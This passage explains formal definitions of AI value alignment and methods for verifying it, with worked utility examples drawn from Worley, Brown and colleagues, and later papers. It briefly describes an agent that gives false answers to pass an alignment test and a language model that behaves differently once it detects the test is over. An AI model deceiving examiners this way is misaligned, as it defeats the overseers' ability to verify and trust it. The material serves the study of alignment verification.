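If H believes that A finds y at least as good as x, then H must also find y at least as good as x. In Worley's informal version, A must learn H's values, and H must know enough about A to believe that A shares them. He kept the first condition because, with only the second, A could count as aligned by hiding its preferences from H.

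If both models are accurate, the first condition reduces to the weak form of order-preserving alignment. The second condition, besides reassuring H, becomes the converse of that form and excludes the indifferent agent. Together they amount to the two-way form, which requires identical rankings. Worley describes Statement 3 as the special case of Statement 5 in which the options are mutually known, but with accurate models Statement 5 is stricter than Statement 3.

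Statement 5 can hold even when both agents are wrong about each other. Suppose A wants the opposite of what H wants but believes H wants the same thing as A, while H believes that A shares H's preferences. Both conditions then hold. Ruling this out would require A's model to capture H's preferences, so that x ≼_H y implies x ≼_A/H y. Combined with Statement 4, this gives the weak form again. H's model of A would need to meet a corresponding requirement, and H would need evidence that both requirements are met.

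This reasoning does not depend on Worley's contested premises. He assumes that such an AI would be conscious, and he holds that every thought of a conscious being has a purpose and therefore a place in a preference ordering. He also proposes treating humanity as if it were a single conscious agent. These premises support the claim that A and H can never have an option in common. The argument about poor models requires only that H's preferences differ from A's record of them. For example, a car's stored estimate of its passenger's wishes can be incomplete or wrong whether or not the car has experiences.

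### Comparing only the best policies

Without some way to test A, H can only guess that A is aligned. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown and colleagues (2021) set out to design a test, like a driver's test, that H could give to any agent with as few questions as possible.

Their definition compares only the policies that are best for each agent. Let OPT(R) be the set of policies that are optimal for a reward function R. A is exactly aligned with H in an environment if

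OPT(R_A) ⊆ OPT(R_H)

so that every policy optimal for A is also optimal for H. If A always follows one of its optimal policies, H then loses nothing by letting A act. When A makes a single choice among sure outcomes, the optimal policies are those that pick one of its favourites:

| Agent | Favourites among w, x, y, z | Exactly aligned | Exactly aligned if w is unavailable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stretched agent | z | Yes | Yes |
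| Tie-breaker | z | Yes | Yes |
| Indifferent agent | w, x, y, z | No | No |
| Spiked agent | w | No | Yes |

Within one environment, the relation is reflexive and transitive, because set inclusion is. It is not symmetric. If only x and y are available, H's favourites are x and y and the tie-breaker's only favourite is y, so H's set includes the tie-breaker's but is not included in it. Rescaling either agent's utilities does not change the relation.

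The definition does not constrain how A ranks anything below its favourites. An agent with utilities 9, 1, 1 and 10 for w, x, y and z passes when all four are available, but picks w when z is unavailable. Requiring inclusion for every finite feasible set would exclude this agent, and would amount to the strict form of order-preserving alignment. An environment with many states imposes a requirement somewhere between inclusion for one feasible set and inclusion for all of them, because A has to act optimally from every state and different states offer different choices.

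In the approximate form, A's policy is aligned to within ε if, from every state, H's expected return is within ε of the best achievable. An A that picks x when z is available is aligned to within 6, and the spiked agent only to within 10. Since ε is in H's units, it changes if H's utilities are rescaled. But the condition applies to every state, so a disaster in one rare state counts in full, unlike in a correlation.

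### What the examiner may ask

To keep the tests short, Brown and colleagues assume that A is rational and that both reward functions are weighted sums of the same features. Shapiro and Schachter's construction is meant to supply such a shared list of features.

The four outcomes show how a weighted sum shortens a test. In terms of two variables (a, b), they are w = (0, 0), x = (2, 0), y = (1, 2) and z = (4, 2), with U_H = 2a + b. Let A's utility be pa + qb, with p and q unknown. A has z as its only favourite if it satisfies three inequalities:

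- z over y requires p > 0.
- z over x requires p + q > 0.
- z over w requires 4p + 2q > 0.

The third follows from the first two, so the examiner can skip that question. Suppose A will also face a second choice, between (1, 0) and (0, 1). H prefers (1, 0), which requires p > q. Since p > 0 follows from p + q > 0 and p > q, the examiner can skip that question too, and two questions are still enough to cover both choices. An A with utility a + 2b fails. One with a − 0.5b passes, even though it wants less of b and H wants more, because this difference doesn't affect what it picks in either choice.

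How many questions the examiner needs depends on what A can be asked:

- **Weights.** If the examiner can read p and q directly, one look is enough.
- **Rewards.** A's reward is 2p for x and p + 2q for y. Answers of 4 and 4 give weights of 2 and 1, while answers of 2 and 5 give 1 and 2. In general, the examiner needs as many well-chosen rewards as there are features.
- **Values.** An action's value is its reward plus the discounted value of what follows. If an action has a value of 9, the next state has a value of 10 and the discount factor is 0.9, the reward is 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0. Values therefore reveal rewards, provided the examiner knows where each action leads.
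- **Preferences.** Each answer gives one inequality, so the examiner has to ask only about those that do not follow from the others.

All these methods work only if A answers truthfully. If A wants to pass and knows H's weights, it can report 2 and 1 whatever its own weights are.

Brown and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, two queries can verify alignment across an infinite set of environments. An example with gambles shows how so few could be enough. Suppose the examiner builds two environments, and in each one A chooses, once with x and once with y, whether to keep the outcome or exchange it for a gamble between z and w. The gamble gives z with a 25% chance in the first environment and a 55% chance in the second. H places x and y 40% of the way up from w to z, so H keeps them in the first environment and exchanges them in the second. Any A that does the same must prefer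 z to w and place x and y between 25% and 55% of the way up. The tie-breaker, which places x at 40% and y at 50%, passes. The stretched agent, which places both at 80%, keeps them in both environments and fails, although it is exactly aligned over the sure outcomes.

This generality requires each query to cover A's whole policy in an environment. With 100 outcomes, the examiner in a test like this one would look at 98 choices in each of the two environments. The test also requires environments made for the purpose, which may be easy to build in a simulation but impossible on a road.

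### Judging by behaviour

An examiner who can only watch what A does in a given environment can't be certain of exact alignment without checking every state, because a sample can miss a rare failure. Brown and colleagues study exact, heuristic and approximate tests, using many gridworlds (simple maps where an agent moves between squares) and a driving task with continuous movement. They also consider people whose values are implicit and who can't write down a reward function for the examiner to use. One reasonable heuristic is to check the states where a wrong action would harm H most. This would catch the spiked agent, but only if the examiner knew that w was possible.

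Behaviour can also suggest the wrong values. Shapiro and Gervasio trained four simulated drivers with the same driving program but different reward functions. The "safe" driver's rewards depended only on the time to impact with the cars in front and behind, yet it strayed furthest from its target speed. The "goldfish" driver, penalised for every manoeuvre as if it had a fishbowl on board, followed other cars most closely, so an observer might well have thought it was the reckless one. Shapiro and Gervasio attribute the close following to its reluctance to change speed, which made it creep up on the car in front.

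For robots that learn routes from people, *Aligning Robot Navigation Behaviors with Human Intentions and Preferences* (2024) checks alignment directly by reporting the Hausdorff distance between the robot's path and the path a person demonstrated. This is the furthest that either path gets from the nearest point on the other, so a single two-metre swerve gives a distance of two metres, however well the rest of the paths match. The measure ignores what the robot swerves into, so a swerve into a flower bed counts the same as one into traffic. It also counts an equally good route around the other side of a tree as a failure. The same work notes that a robot that learns H's values still needs to be tested. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a 2016 model in which a robot is rewarded according to a person's reward function without initially knowing it, the robot's policy eventually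 converges to what the person wants, but the model includes no way to verify that it has.

*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) represents a language model's alignment as a hidden hypothesis that determines how the model behaves after every possible history of interaction, given any other information it has at the time. A finite test covers only some of these histories. If an examiner initially thinks an aligned and an unaligned hypothesis equally likely, and both predict the same behaviour throughout the test, the odds remain even however many answers the model gives. If the model's other information includes signs that a test is under way, it may also behave differently once the test is over.

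A more recent paper, *Alignment via Generalization* (2026), gives up certainty about any single reward function. It replaces H's values with a population of requirements, each with its own way of scoring errors, its own distribution of examples and its own pass mark. The question is then whether a system will meet untested requirements from this population. By ordinary sampling theory, if A is fixed in advance and meets 300 requirements drawn at random, an examiner can be 95% confident that it fails no more than about 1% of the population. That 1% could include the requirement that A never choose w. The paper also leaves open whether the population captures what people want.
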